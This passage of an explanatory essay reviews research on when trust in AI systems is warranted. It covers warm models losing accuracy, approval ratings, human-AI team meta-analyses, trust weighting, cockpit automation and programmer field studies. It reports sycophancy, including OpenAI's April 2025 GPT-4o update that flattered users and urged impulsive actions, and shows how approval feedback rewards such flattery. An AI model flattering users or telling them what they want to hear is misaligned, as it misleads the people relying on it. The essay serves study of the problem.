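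The training also made the models less accurate. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase in the main statistical analysis was 7.43 points, compared with original error rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average is a better guide to the typical effect. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the three researchers work, gives an example on a page with the same title. Most models reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

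The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When users included a false belief with their question, the error rate of warm models was 11 points higher than that of the originals. Standard tests contain few such remarks, so they could miss the conditions in which a warm model is least reliable.

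To test whether any training might have caused the damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, produced smaller and less consistent losses.

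Answer length did not explain the result either. The warm models gave shorter answers, and longer answers were wrong less often, but only by 0.32 percentage points for every 100 extra characters. After allowing for length, the effect of warmth was still 6.99 points. The small benefit of longer answers also suggests how a cue can mislead people even when it carries some information. On that estimate, an answer 500 characters longer would be wrong only 1.6 points less often, which would justify very little extra trust.

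Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment shows that a model's manner and ability are hard to change separately. If the supplier of the crack detector retrained its language model to sound friendlier, the airline's old test results might no longer apply, even though the supplier meant to change only the wording. The experiment does not show that the warm models gained trust as they lost accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether users trusted them more, and a warm style had no overall effect on trust in Cheng's experiment.

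### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

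ChatGPT users can mark a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI uses these signals in training. In an explanation copied to its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed its use of feedback for the model's responses becoming "overly supportive but disingenuous". It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

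In its longer account, the company also admitted that it had not caught the problem before launch (quoted by the blogger lennxa in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). Users noticed the flattery soon after the release, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week, so a great many people could have received such responses by then.

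Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch. A user who had learned from experience what one version did well might open ChatGPT the next day and find a different model. Her trust could have been warranted on 24 April and misplaced on 26 April, possibly without any sign of the change on the screen.

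OpenAI promised to change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also planned more safeguards for honesty and more ways for users to test models and comment on them, according to a copy of its first post on Longterm Wiki. Constellation Research reports a further conclusion that developers should test a model's behaviour and personality as they would any safety risk. Such testing addresses the fault most directly. More comments from users would help only if OpenAI asked them for something other than immediate approval, because relying on such approval had misled it.

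### Why approval ratings reward the wrong changes

An assistant's approval rate can rise as its answers get worse. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, users ask whether they are right about something, and 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Suppose also that 80% of users press thumbs-up when the assistant agrees with them, and 40% do when it contradicts them. An honest assistant that answers everyone correctly gets 640 + 80 = 720 thumbs-up, an approval rate of 72%. A flattering assistant that agrees with everyone gets 800, a rate of 80%, but gives 200 users a wrong answer.

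Asking users again later could correct some of this. If half of the 200 misled people discovered the mistake and withdrew their approval, the flattering assistant's total would fall to 720, the same as the honest one's. But some people would never discover it. For example, someone whose assistant tells her she was right in a quarrel may lose a friend and still think the advice was good.

Training can strengthen the effect. Many developers ask people to choose between responses, then train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may be why models write explanations that are more convincing than their internal confidence justifies, since people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm models may make errors for a similar reason, because people who rate responses may reward warmth over correctness when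 the two conflict. Neither experiment tested its explanation directly, but Cheng's participants rated flattering responses higher in quality, which fits both explanations well.

Developers can still use approval ratings to learn whether users find a model rude, confusing or tiresome, but they should not treat higher ratings as evidence that a new version is more trustworthy or as a reason to release it. Ratings are least reliable when the user is mistaken, because the honest answer is then unwelcome. If approval rises in those conversations but accuracy does not, developers have reason to suspect flattery.

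### Which cues deserve trust

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Vera Liao and Shyam Sundar set out a model that helps explain these results. In the model, users can't directly observe a system's ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process, so they judge these from cues. The cues come from the AI's output, information about the AI (such as test scores and explanations) and the design of the interaction (such as the look of the screen). Users either examine a cue carefully or apply a rule of thumb to it, and they are more likely to do the latter when they lack time, knowledge or motivation.

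One such rule is that a system that can explain itself must be capable. People can apply it without following the explanation, which would account for the extra confidence Steyvers's participants placed in longer text. Another rule is that an AI must be good if it agrees with one's own opinion. Liao and Sundar consider this acceptable for an expert but often unfounded for a novice. An experienced mechanic is usually right about a blade, so a detector that often agrees with her is probably good. But when a person has misjudged a quarrel, an AI's agreement with her is no evidence that the AI is good. The flattering replies in Cheng's experiments may have gained trust through this rule.

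Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the system's maker uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the system, and it leads the intended users to a level of trust that matches this quality. A product name that overstates what the system can do fails the first condition, and a friendly tone in a crack detector fails the second. The detector's score on short-haul engines is true and relevant, but it fails the third condition if mechanics assume it applies to every engine.

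The third condition depends on the users as much as on the cue. Liao and Sundar imagine an app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends them to the patients' doctors to check. A doctor might read an explanation closely and find a flaw in it, while a patient might be reassured just because the app gives an explanation. Liao and Sundar recommend testing a cue with Jacovi and colleagues' method. If that takes too many resources, designers can at least ask whether users are able and willing to examine the cue, and whether it is likely to trigger a bad rule of thumb.

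A dishonest developer can copy a truthful cue if doing so takes no money or effort. Liao and Sundar therefore want the industry to favour cues that take a lot of money or effort to produce, an idea they take from evolutionary theory. Some animal signals are reliable because a weak animal could not produce them. For AI, examples include thorough documentation, a record of audits and certification by an established review board. However, small companies may be unable to pay for such evidence even when their systems are good.

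A cue is useful if it is harder for an untrustworthy system to obtain than for a trustworthy one. Expense alone does not ensure this. A polished interface can be expensive, but it costs the same whether the detector behind it finds cracks or misses them. An independent test on blades of known condition is more informative because a bad detector would fail it, however much its maker paid. Warmth is a poor cue by this standard. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer with a few thousand rewritten responses, and those models got worse.

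### When expressed doubt makes trust better founded

A phrase such as "I am not sure" is also part of an AI's manner, but it can give users information they need. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed responses from participants who had seen different wordings, keeping only the cases in which the explanation happened to express doubt when the model's internal confidence was low and certainty when it was high. In these cases, participants estimated the models' accuracy more closely than they did with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

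Trust that follows such wording is at least partly warranted, because the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, the wording reflects its confidence, and people's trust responds to the wording. If damage to the model lowered its confidence, users would read more expressions of doubt and trust it less. The same words would be useless if a developer added them to a random fifth of the answers to make the model seem modest.

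The experiment used a selection from existing results, so no participant worked with a model whose wording reliably matched its confidence. Participants had seen expressions of doubt attached to both good and bad answers, so they had no reason to learn that the wording meant anything. People who worked with a consistently honest model might pay more attention to its expressions of doubt. On the other hand, the experiment used questions with short answers, and a single phrase of doubt may be less helpful in a long response that mixes facts with guesses.

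The better estimates did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. In the cases where they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Honest wording helped them recognise a doubtful answer, but most of them did not know a better one. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when confidence was given as a number.

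A mechanic can do more with a warning because she can examine the blade. Suppose the detector misjudges 10 of 100 short-haul blades, and she has time to recheck 20 by hand without error. If the detector marks 20 blades "not sure" and these include 7 of its errors, rechecking them leaves 3 errors. If it marked 20 blades this way at random, rechecking them would leave about 8.

The benefit may not carry over to long-haul engines. Suppose the detector now gets 30 blades in 100 wrong but still labels only 20 "not sure", of which 6 are errors. Picking 20 blades at random would also catch 6 errors on average, and the detector reports the other 24 errors confidently. Before relying on the "not sure" label, the airline would have to check that it still marks the likely errors on the new engines.

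A developer who aims for perceived trust has a reason to remove expressions of doubt even where they work. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people trusted an answer most when its wording expressed certainty, so a detector whose messages always sounded certain would probably score better on a trust questionnaire than one whose messages sometimes expressed doubt. The mechanics would then lose the signal that had led them to 7 of the detector's 10 errors on the short-haul engines.

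## Models and pooled experiments on when trust improves a team's results

Mechanics who use the crack detector may find more cracks than they did before but still fewer than the detector would find alone. A team achieves complementarity only if it does better than both the person and the AI would alone. Doing better than the person is much easier because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains, someone whose AI is more accurate than she is can improve her results just by always following it. In that case, it is unclear why she should be involved unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

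### Pooled results from 2020 to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, all of which reported results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers supplied 370 comparisons, mostly with older AI that does not generate text or images.

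The differences are measured in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores, so that experiments measuring accuracy, errors or quality can be compared on one scale. The teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team did better than about 74% of people without AI. But the teams scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 lower.

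AI therefore usually helped people, but on average the better of the two working alone had better measured results than the person and the AI together. An employer can use this finding only if she knows which of them is better at the task. The researchers knew because the experiments had tested both, but an airline that has never tested its detector on long-haul engines can't make that choice.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of experiment.

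| Comparisons | Team's score against the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (could be due to chance) |
| Person better than the AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams do better at creative work because the person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. Only three of the experiments divided the task between them in advance, which is too few to show whether that works better.

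To explain why it matters whether people or the AI do better alone, Vaccaro and colleagues describe research that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On bird photographs, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's answer to it.

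The figures fit that idea. Someone who followed the AI on a random 78% of the hotel reviews, and her own judgement on the rest, would also have been right about 69% of the time, so people could have got this result without being able to tell good advice from bad. Randomly mixing people's answers about birds with the AI's could not have produced 90% accuracy, so people must have recognised many of the AI's mistakes or used its answers to notice their own.

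Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to the teams' results. But the experiments varied so much that the average effect of −0.23 is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. The experiments also reflect the tasks researchers chose to study, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing among fixed options.

### The same shortfall with generative AI

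The shortfall persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI, with almost no studies in common. The release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than the better of the person and the AI.

The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because the other 91% came from experiments that did not report how the AI performed alone. Those experiments can show that people did better with AI than without it, but not whether people and AI together did better than the AI alone. A developer who cites hundreds of such gains may therefore have no evidence of complementarity.

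Teams did better by both standards when the person and the AI divided the work. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments that included explanations, which the earlier review did not find. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The agents could have missed studies or misread designs, so the agreement with the 2024 result is more convincing than the exact size of either figure.

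### Whether people had a chance to learn

The experiments may have put the human members of the teams at a disadvantage. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 studies from the 2024 review and found that a typical one was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Only ten studies showed participants the right answer after each case. In the others, people had little way to learn how good the AI was.

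Teams scored 0.17 below the better of the person and the AI in studies without feedback and 0.12 above it in studies with feedback, but the difference between the two groups of studies could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice, with teams scoring 0.31 below the better party without feedback and 0.30 above it with feedback. Explanations may help people only after they have seen which ones accompany wrong answers.

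This result is suggestive, not established. Only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, their average effect could still be zero or negative, and none of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary only feedback.

### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

When a team scores below its AI working alone, people seem to have relied on the AI too little. Yet researchers who examine such experiments case by case often find that the main loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute this contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which mixes how often people follow the AI with whether they follow it in the right cases.

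They separate the two by comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. She sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the likelier one. Her score is the benchmark, the most any real person could expect to achieve by choosing between the two answers. The baseline is the score from always following the person or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most a team could gain from complementarity.

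Suppose the mechanics and the detector disagree about 100 blades, and an engineer later determines who was right in each case. The detector is right on 90% of the 60 compressor blades and 10% of the 40 turbine blades. Always following the detector gives 58 correct verdicts. The rational decision-maker follows it on compressor blades, sides with the mechanics on turbine blades, and gets 90 correct, a possible gain of 32.

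| | Follows the detector on compressor blades | Follows it on turbine blades | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational decision-maker | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 |
| Day crew | 50 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 74 |
| Night crew | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74 |

Both crews miss 16 of the 32 verdicts, but for different reasons. The day crew follows the detector in 60 disagreements, which is as often as it should, but in ten of these it should have kept its own verdict. Guo and colleagues call this discrimination loss. The night crew follows the detector 80 times, and a crew that follows it that often can expect at most 74 right verdicts, so its shortfall is reliance loss. Telling the night crew to trust the detector less on turbine blades would fix its problem, while the day crew needs help recognising which blades the detector judges well.

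The framework also accounts for how serious each mistake is, unlike measures that only count right and wrong advice. For example, if the mechanic and the detector are equally likely to be right about a blade, it hardly matters whether she follows her own judgment or the detector.

Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and others in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Explanations did not improve the results further, and Bansal's team suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering everyone's trust would have barely helped.

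In Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, by contrast, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by overruling it. The failure to achieve complementarity is therefore weak evidence about the participants' trust in the AI.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique. Guo and colleagues' main method in effect gives the rational decision-maker the answers, so it probably exaggerates how much people could have gained. They report that a more cautious method supports the same conclusions. But the finding that poor discrimination caused the larger share of the loss in Bansal's experiment is more certain than the exact size of that share.

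### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

A mechanic can also go wrong by treating the detector's judgment as independent when it relies on mostly the same evidence as hers. If both judge a blade by the same dark line, their agreement adds little evidence that the line is a crack. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model this problem mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*.

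In the model, a person chooses between two equally likely answers, such as "cracked" or "sound". The person and the AI each have a number of cues, or small pieces of evidence. The strength of each one's evidence is the number of cues multiplied by how informative each cue is. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

How she uses the AI's evidence depends on her awareness of the overlap, from none to complete, and on the weight she gives the evidence after allowing for the overlap she perceives. A weight of 1 means she takes the evidence at face value, and lower weights mean she discounts it. Kong and colleagues call this weight "trust", though it is closer to reliance.

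Let H be the strength of the person's evidence, A the strength of the AI's, L the overlap and w the weight. For a person who ignores the overlap completely, accuracy depends on one number:

r = (H + wA) / √(2 × (H + w(w + 2L)A))

The chance that she is right is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below r. For the person alone, r is √(H/2), and for the AI alone, it is √(A/2). In the team's formula, the numerator adds up the evidence, and the denominator measures how much random errors in the evidence can mislead her. Overlap appears only in the denominator, so it adds to the errors without adding to the evidence.

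Suppose the mechanic has 20 cues and the detector has 10, eight of which she also has. If each cue has strength 0.1, H is 2, A is 1 and L is 0.8. The mechanic alone has r = 1 and is right 84.1% of the time. The detector alone has r = 0.707 and is right 76.0% of the time. If she gives its evidence full weight, r = 3/√9.2 = 0.989 and she is right 83.9% of the time, slightly less often than she is alone. If she gives it a weight of 0.3, r = 2.3/√5.14 = 1.014 and she is right 84.5% of the time.

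If she gives the detector full weight, she counts the eight shared cues twice and the 12 that only she has once. When the shared cues point the wrong way, their error also counts twice, and the detector's two new cues are too few to make up for it. At a weight of 0.3, she counts the shared cues only 1.3 times. She makes less use of the new cues, but that loss is smaller than the gain from less double-counting.

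The gain is small, about six more right verdicts in 1,000 than at full weight. She could gain more if the detector showed her its two new cues separately, because she could then combine all 22 cues properly and be right 85.3% of the time.

If a person ignores the overlap, fully trusting the AI does harm only when the overlap is above one half and the AI is fairly weak. With an overlap of 0.8, the harm disappears once the AI detector alone is correct about 78% of the time. A person who is fully aware of the overlap and weights the evidence correctly never does worse with the AI than without it.

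The best weight in this example is one third, which produces the same verdicts as full awareness of the overlap. So a mechanic who vaguely discounts the detector could behave identically to one who understands how much it repeats her own evidence. Their behavior would differ after an update gave the detector new kinds of evidence, because only the second would have a reason to give it more weight.

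### What workers did with two chatbots

Kong and colleagues then applied the model to ChatBench, an experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either GPT-4o or the smaller and weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The analysis uses 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers who answered alone, then saw the AI recommend a definite option and answered again.

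Workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below GPT-4o's 88.4% alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, not significantly different from Llama's 78.7% alone. Despite the large gain over working alone, neither group clearly achieved complementarity, which means doing better than both the workers alone and the AI alone.

Kong and colleagues estimated from the workers' choices that the workers gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.285, a little over a quarter of the rational weight in the model. They then simulated a rule that chose between the worker's and the AI's answers, using the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. For GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. For Llama, there was almost no lost accuracy to recover,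 and the rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers.

Kong and colleagues think the workers beat the rule with Llama because they could read its reasoning and spot bad answers. This also casts doubt on how far the estimated weight measures distrust. The researchers judged the AI's evidence by how often it got each question right in up to 50 attempts. Workers never saw that record, so they may have had good reason to be cautious and give the evidence little weight.

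The experiment assigned each worker an AI at random, so it resembles Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust. In cases matched by whether the worker and the AI were each right or wrong, workers' final answers were right about equally often with either AI. Workers seem to have judged individual answers to some extent, but those with GPT-4o showed no sign of learning to trust it more overall. The test could have missed a small difference.

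ChatBench provides little evidence on the model's most surprising prediction, that less trust can help. In Kong and colleagues' preferred estimates, the overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which double-counting does harm. Another of their methods gave 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing the order. Their estimates of workers' awareness of the overlap ranged from about a third to complete, so they can rule out little more than that workers ignored it entirely.

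### Why no fixed level of trust is a good target

The model makes the strong assumptions that the evidence follows bell curves, that the AI conveys all of its evidence, and that the person knows how strong both sides are and applies the same weight every time. It also has two options per question, while ChatBench had four. Both the model and Guo and colleagues' framework need a settled decision problem, which Benk and Sokol say many important decisions lack. The model's numbers are therefore illustrations and don't justify setting a mechanic's trust at one third.

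If no single weight works even under these simplified conditions, there is little reason to expect one to work in a real hangar. The table applies the formula to three different detectors, each paired with the same mechanic, who is right 84.1% of the time alone.

| Detector | Right alone | Team at weight 0.3 | Team at weight 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 1, overlap 0.8 | 76.0% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 0.33 |
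| Strength 1, overlap 0.2 | 76.0% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 0.89 |
| Strength 4, overlap 0.4 | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 3 |

The two weaker detectors are equally accurate, but one should get nearly three times the weight of the other. A designer who matched trust to accuracy alone would treat them the same. With the strongest detector, the mechanic should count its evidence three times as heavily as her own, because it already includes much of what she knows. Even if she gave its evidence full weight, she would do slightly worse than the detector alone.

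A target such as "70% of advice accepted" or "trust of 5 out of 7" would therefore suit one detector and harm the users of another. The right level depends on how well the AI and the person each perform and how much their evidence overlaps, and all three can change with a software update, a new engine or a newly hired mechanic. Even the right overall level is not enough, since the day crew followed the detector exactly as often as it should have and still lost half of the possible gain.

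Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, tried to guide trust one case at a time. They used algorithms that learn from past outcomes which opinions to trust in which circumstances, whether the opinions come from people or from AI. On data from earlier experiments, following the algorithms' advice would have earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original decisions. Henrique and Santos have not tested whether people would follow that advice. A mechanic would also have to decide how far to trust the algorithm, which learned from past blades and could be wrong about new ones.

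## Field studies and accident reports from teams at work

Most of the experiments in the pooled reviews lasted a single session and paired one person with one AI. An airline's mechanics work with each other as well as with the crack detector, and they use it for years alongside other tasks. Team simulators, field studies and accident investigations come closer to those conditions, but researchers have less control over what happens in them, so it is harder to tell whether people's trust depends on what the system can do.

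### Teams flying a simulated drone

In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) had 22 pairs of students fly a simulated military drone. One student planned the route and the other photographed targets. Both sent text messages to a pilot they believed was an AI, but who was a trained experimenter with a restricted vocabulary. Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, in two sessions a week or two apart.

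During the missions, the experimenters sometimes made a shared display fail or made the pilot misunderstand a message. Near the end of the tenth mission, they simulated a cyber-attack that made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it. About 65% of teams overcame the display failures and 64% overcame the misunderstandings, but only 41% dealt with the attack.

The students answered 25 questions about trust after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. McNeese and colleagues sorted the teams into low, medium and high performers and concluded that low performers trusted the pilot less. The evidence for this is thin, because performance made no significant difference to trust across all the questions. It made a significant difference on six individual questions, but five were about the other student. The sixth asked whether participants would tell the pilot about their own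 mistakes. On that question, low performers averaged 3.31 out of 5, medium performers 4.35 and high performers 3.79, and only the gap between low and medium was significant.

Even a strong correlation would not have shown that raising trust raises performance. The students reported their trust after flying, so success may have raised it. Low performers also trusted each other less, which suggests that something else, such as poor communication, lowered both their scores and their trust. The pilot followed the same rules on every team, so differences in trust between teams probably had little to do with its ability.

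In a hypothetical study, ten teams communicate well, score 900 points and rate their trust at 4, while another ten communicate badly, score 600 and rate their trust at 3. Trust and scores are perfectly correlated. If a designer gives the pilot a friendlier manner, the second group's trust may rise to 4, but their messages will be no clearer and they will still score 600. McNeese and colleagues write at one point that low trust causes poor performance, but they also call the direction of causation an open question, and their design supports only the second statement.

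Average trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 to 3.54 between the two questionnaires, whether teams performed well or badly. The paper's text describes the change as significant, although its table gives a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. McNeese and colleagues suggest that a poor opinion formed in the first session carried over into the second. Another possible explanation is the cyber-attack, which came in the last ten minutes before the second questionnaire. Students who had just caught their pilot flying off course and denying it had good reason to trust it less.

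High performers also enjoyed working with the pilot less over time, with their rating falling from 3.19 to 2.55, and it came to seem less like a real person to them. A company that judged its AI by how much people liked working with it would have worried most about the teams with the best results.

*Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021), a journal version, reports the same main findings. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) uses the same method to study how teammates interact while the display or the pilot is failing. This approach fits the view of trust as a working relationship, which a score at the end of a session can miss.

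The US Army ran a similar exercise in which teams operated a simulated robotic vehicle on a gunnery range. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, the report on the exercise, concludes that neither questionnaires nor performance ratings fully capture a team's trust, and recommends combining several kinds of measurement. More measurements would describe these teams better, but an experimenter would have to change the pilot's ability and its manner separately to show what causes what.

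### The F-16's ground collision system

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working jet into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force's F-16s carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) to prevent these crashes, which engineers call controlled flight into terrain. The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it takes over, rolls the jet upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

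The system's designers ranked three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The system must not cause an accident itself, and it must not interfere with the pilot during low flying and combat. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because a pilot may go a whole career without needing a rescue, while an oversensitive system could interrupt her every week.

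Suppose a fleet's pilots will face 100 situations in which their jets would hit the ground without the system. One version of the system reacts early and would prevent 98 of the crashes if every pilot left it on, but it interrupts so many normal flights that half the pilots switch it off, so it prevents about 49. Another version reacts only at the last moment and would prevent 90, but it almost never interrupts a normal flight, so every pilot leaves it on and it prevents all 90.

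Designers can limit how many unwanted interventions they will accept from a system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), which draws on the views of test pilots, lists such a "nuisance budget" among its subjects. The limit protects pilots' trust by improving the system, and engineers can test whether the system meets it.

*Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides cleared for public release in 2017, dates the system's development to 1983 or earlier and reports that pilots fiercely resisted it at first, despite its potential to save lives. By the time of the slides, the system had four confirmed saves. The first was in Syria, according to *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, a Wright-Patterson AFB page about research on pilots' trust in the system.

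A confirmed save is good evidence that the system can do what it is trusted to do, because the jet would otherwise have crashed. News of it also reaches other pilots, most of whom will never need the system and so can learn about its saves only from others. The researchers who studied the pilots' trust therefore hoped for more news reports of saves.

The saves probably helped to raise trust, but the slides also credit extensive interviews and surveys of pilots, the system's visibility, its transparent design and repeated improvements. Some of these made the system better, while others made it better known. They all happened in the same years and across the same force, so nobody can separate their effects. The history is consistent with trust following performance, but doesn't prove that it did.

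Pilots also have much better evidence about some of the requirements than about others. They would notice within days if an update made the system interrupt normal flying, and would trust it less, but they might fly for years without noticing that an update had stopped it from preventing collisions. Their own experience is therefore likely to warrant their trust that the system will not impede them, while their trust that it will save them has to rest on tests and other pilots' rescues. Four saves do not give a success rate, because the count leaves out any crashes the system should have prevented but did not.

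These judgements are possible only because the contract is narrow. A pilot who trusts Auto-GCAS to pull up before a crash need not trust it to choose a target or plan a route. The Air Force's researchers surveyed pilots about both Auto-GCAS and new forms of autonomy, but trust in one system is not evidence that pilots should trust the others.

*Distrust of Automation* also describes the opposite danger, distrust of a working system. It discusses the crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk helicopter that killed seven US Marines and four members of the Louisiana National Guard, and examines why crews are reluctant to use automation. Such distrust can be as deadly as trust in a broken system when a crew has lost sight of the horizon.

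Flight tests let researchers watch trust form before a system enters service. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied people working with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They argue that lists of factors that affect trust give a static picture, and they describe how trust and the threshold at which people act on it shift over time as those factors change. Their analysis covers normal operations, so it provides little evidence about whether trust would fall as it should if the aircraft performed worse.

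### Whether AI tools made programmers faster

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a field experiment with programmers in early 2025. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's abstract. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models.

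The developers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and after finishing, they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI than without it.

If the contract is "helps me finish sooner", the developers trusted the tools too much, and using the tools barely changed that. They had little chance to notice the mistake because each did a given task only once, with or without AI. The tools may still have made the work less tiring or more pleasant, so the result does not show that the developers were wrong to like them.

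The trial is now dated because the tools have changed a great deal. Its estimate was also imprecise, since the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. In August 2025, METR (2026) started a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, who brought more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took an estimated 4% less.

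| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges are consistent with no change. METR also considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

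An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves no time on 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so it saves 20 hours, or 20%. If she holds back 30 of those 40, the experiment includes only 70 tasks and measures a saving of five hours, or about 7%.

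METR believes AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than it had a year before, but it calls its data very weak evidence about how much more. Some developers reported very large gains, though the original trial is a good reason to doubt such reports. The developers who trusted AI most were the least willing to let anyone compare their work with and without it, so the experiment cannot determine whether the reported gains were real or whether their trust was fully warranted.

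### How users of coding agents change their supervision

Logs of ordinary use avoid this problem, since nobody has to give up the AI. They also cover people with far more practice than the participants in most experiments. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. A coding agent can write, change and run software by itself, sometimes for many minutes, while its user watches or does something else.

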